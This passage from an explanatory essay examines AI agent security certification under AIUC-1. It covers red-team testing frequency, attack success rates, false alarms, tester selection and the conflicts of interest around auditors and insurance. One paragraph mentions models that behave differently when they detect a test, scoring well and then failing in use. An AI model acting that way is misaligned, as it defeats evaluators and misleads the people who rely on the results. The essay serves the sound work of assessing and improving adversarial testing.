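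Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in evaluation performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. Suppose a new prompt raises the attacker's success rate from 0.5% to 1%. The share of attacks that the agent resists falls from 99.5% to 99%, far less than a 10% change, but the average number of attempts an attacker needs falls from 200 to 100. A vendor would probably ignore the change if it tracked resistance rather than the attack success rate, which doubles.

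Some vendors offer continuous testing as an alternative to annual tests. Evolve Security's *AIUC-1* argues that a company can't wait for its annual test because attackers can use language models to look for new gaps at any time. This argument favours Evolve Security's own business, but the problem is real. OWASP's checklist *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance* similarly calls for developers to run a fixed set of attacks on every model update.

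Frequent automated tests can produce false alarms. If an agent's true attack success rate is 0.5%, a set of 1,000 attacks would succeed five times on average, but chance alone would produce ten or more successes about 3% of the time. A vendor that tests every day and treats ten successes as an alarm would see about one false alarm a month. A fixed set of attacks also doesn't measure how well the agent would withstand an attacker who adapts. The strictest level of the OWASP checklist adds a check for models that behave differently when they detect a test, since such a model could score well and then fail in use.

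A vendor could run the automated tests after every change and bring in experts when the model, tools or permissions change. AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the vendor can show that the rest is unaffected. This is reasonable when a permission is removed but harder to justify when the model is replaced, because a new model may respond differently to almost any input.

### Who chooses the tester

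A vendor that wants a long time-to-compromise has a reason to hire a weak tester, who will take longer to break in. It can get a similar result from good testers by choosing which test to publish. Suppose equally skilled testers need 40 hours on average, with exponentially distributed times. If the vendor commissions five tests and publishes only the longest, the published time will average about 91 hours.

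Under AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests, so the vendor can't choose a weak tester. As Zeltser points out, the vendor still has some influence over the result, because it chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, and the standard doesn't define "AI agent". BSI also offers audits for the certificate, so auditors may have to compete for business, and a vendor may prefer an auditor that asks fewer questions.

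Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. He compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps vendors fix problems before it tests them, so it is partly testing the results of its own advice.

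AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would directly cost the company money, which gives it a reason to test properly. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of the founders and an auditor from Schellman, makes the same case and says the insurance is tied to the Lloyd's of London market. The argument is strongest if AIUC bears much of each loss itself. If other insurers bear most of it, AIUC gains from every additional certificate but loses little when one proves worthless. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could lead to "correlated false confidence".

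AIUC-1 requires a record of testers' independence and qualifications for tests of tool calls, and such a record helps a buyer spot an obviously unsuitable tester. She can also ask the vendor for the results of every test it commissioned, including those in which the testers failed, or choose the testers herself and pay them a bonus for breaking in. To check their skill, she could first have them attack a reference agent that other experts usually break in about five hours. If they need 30 hours, their failure to break the vendor's agent in two weeks is much less reassuring.
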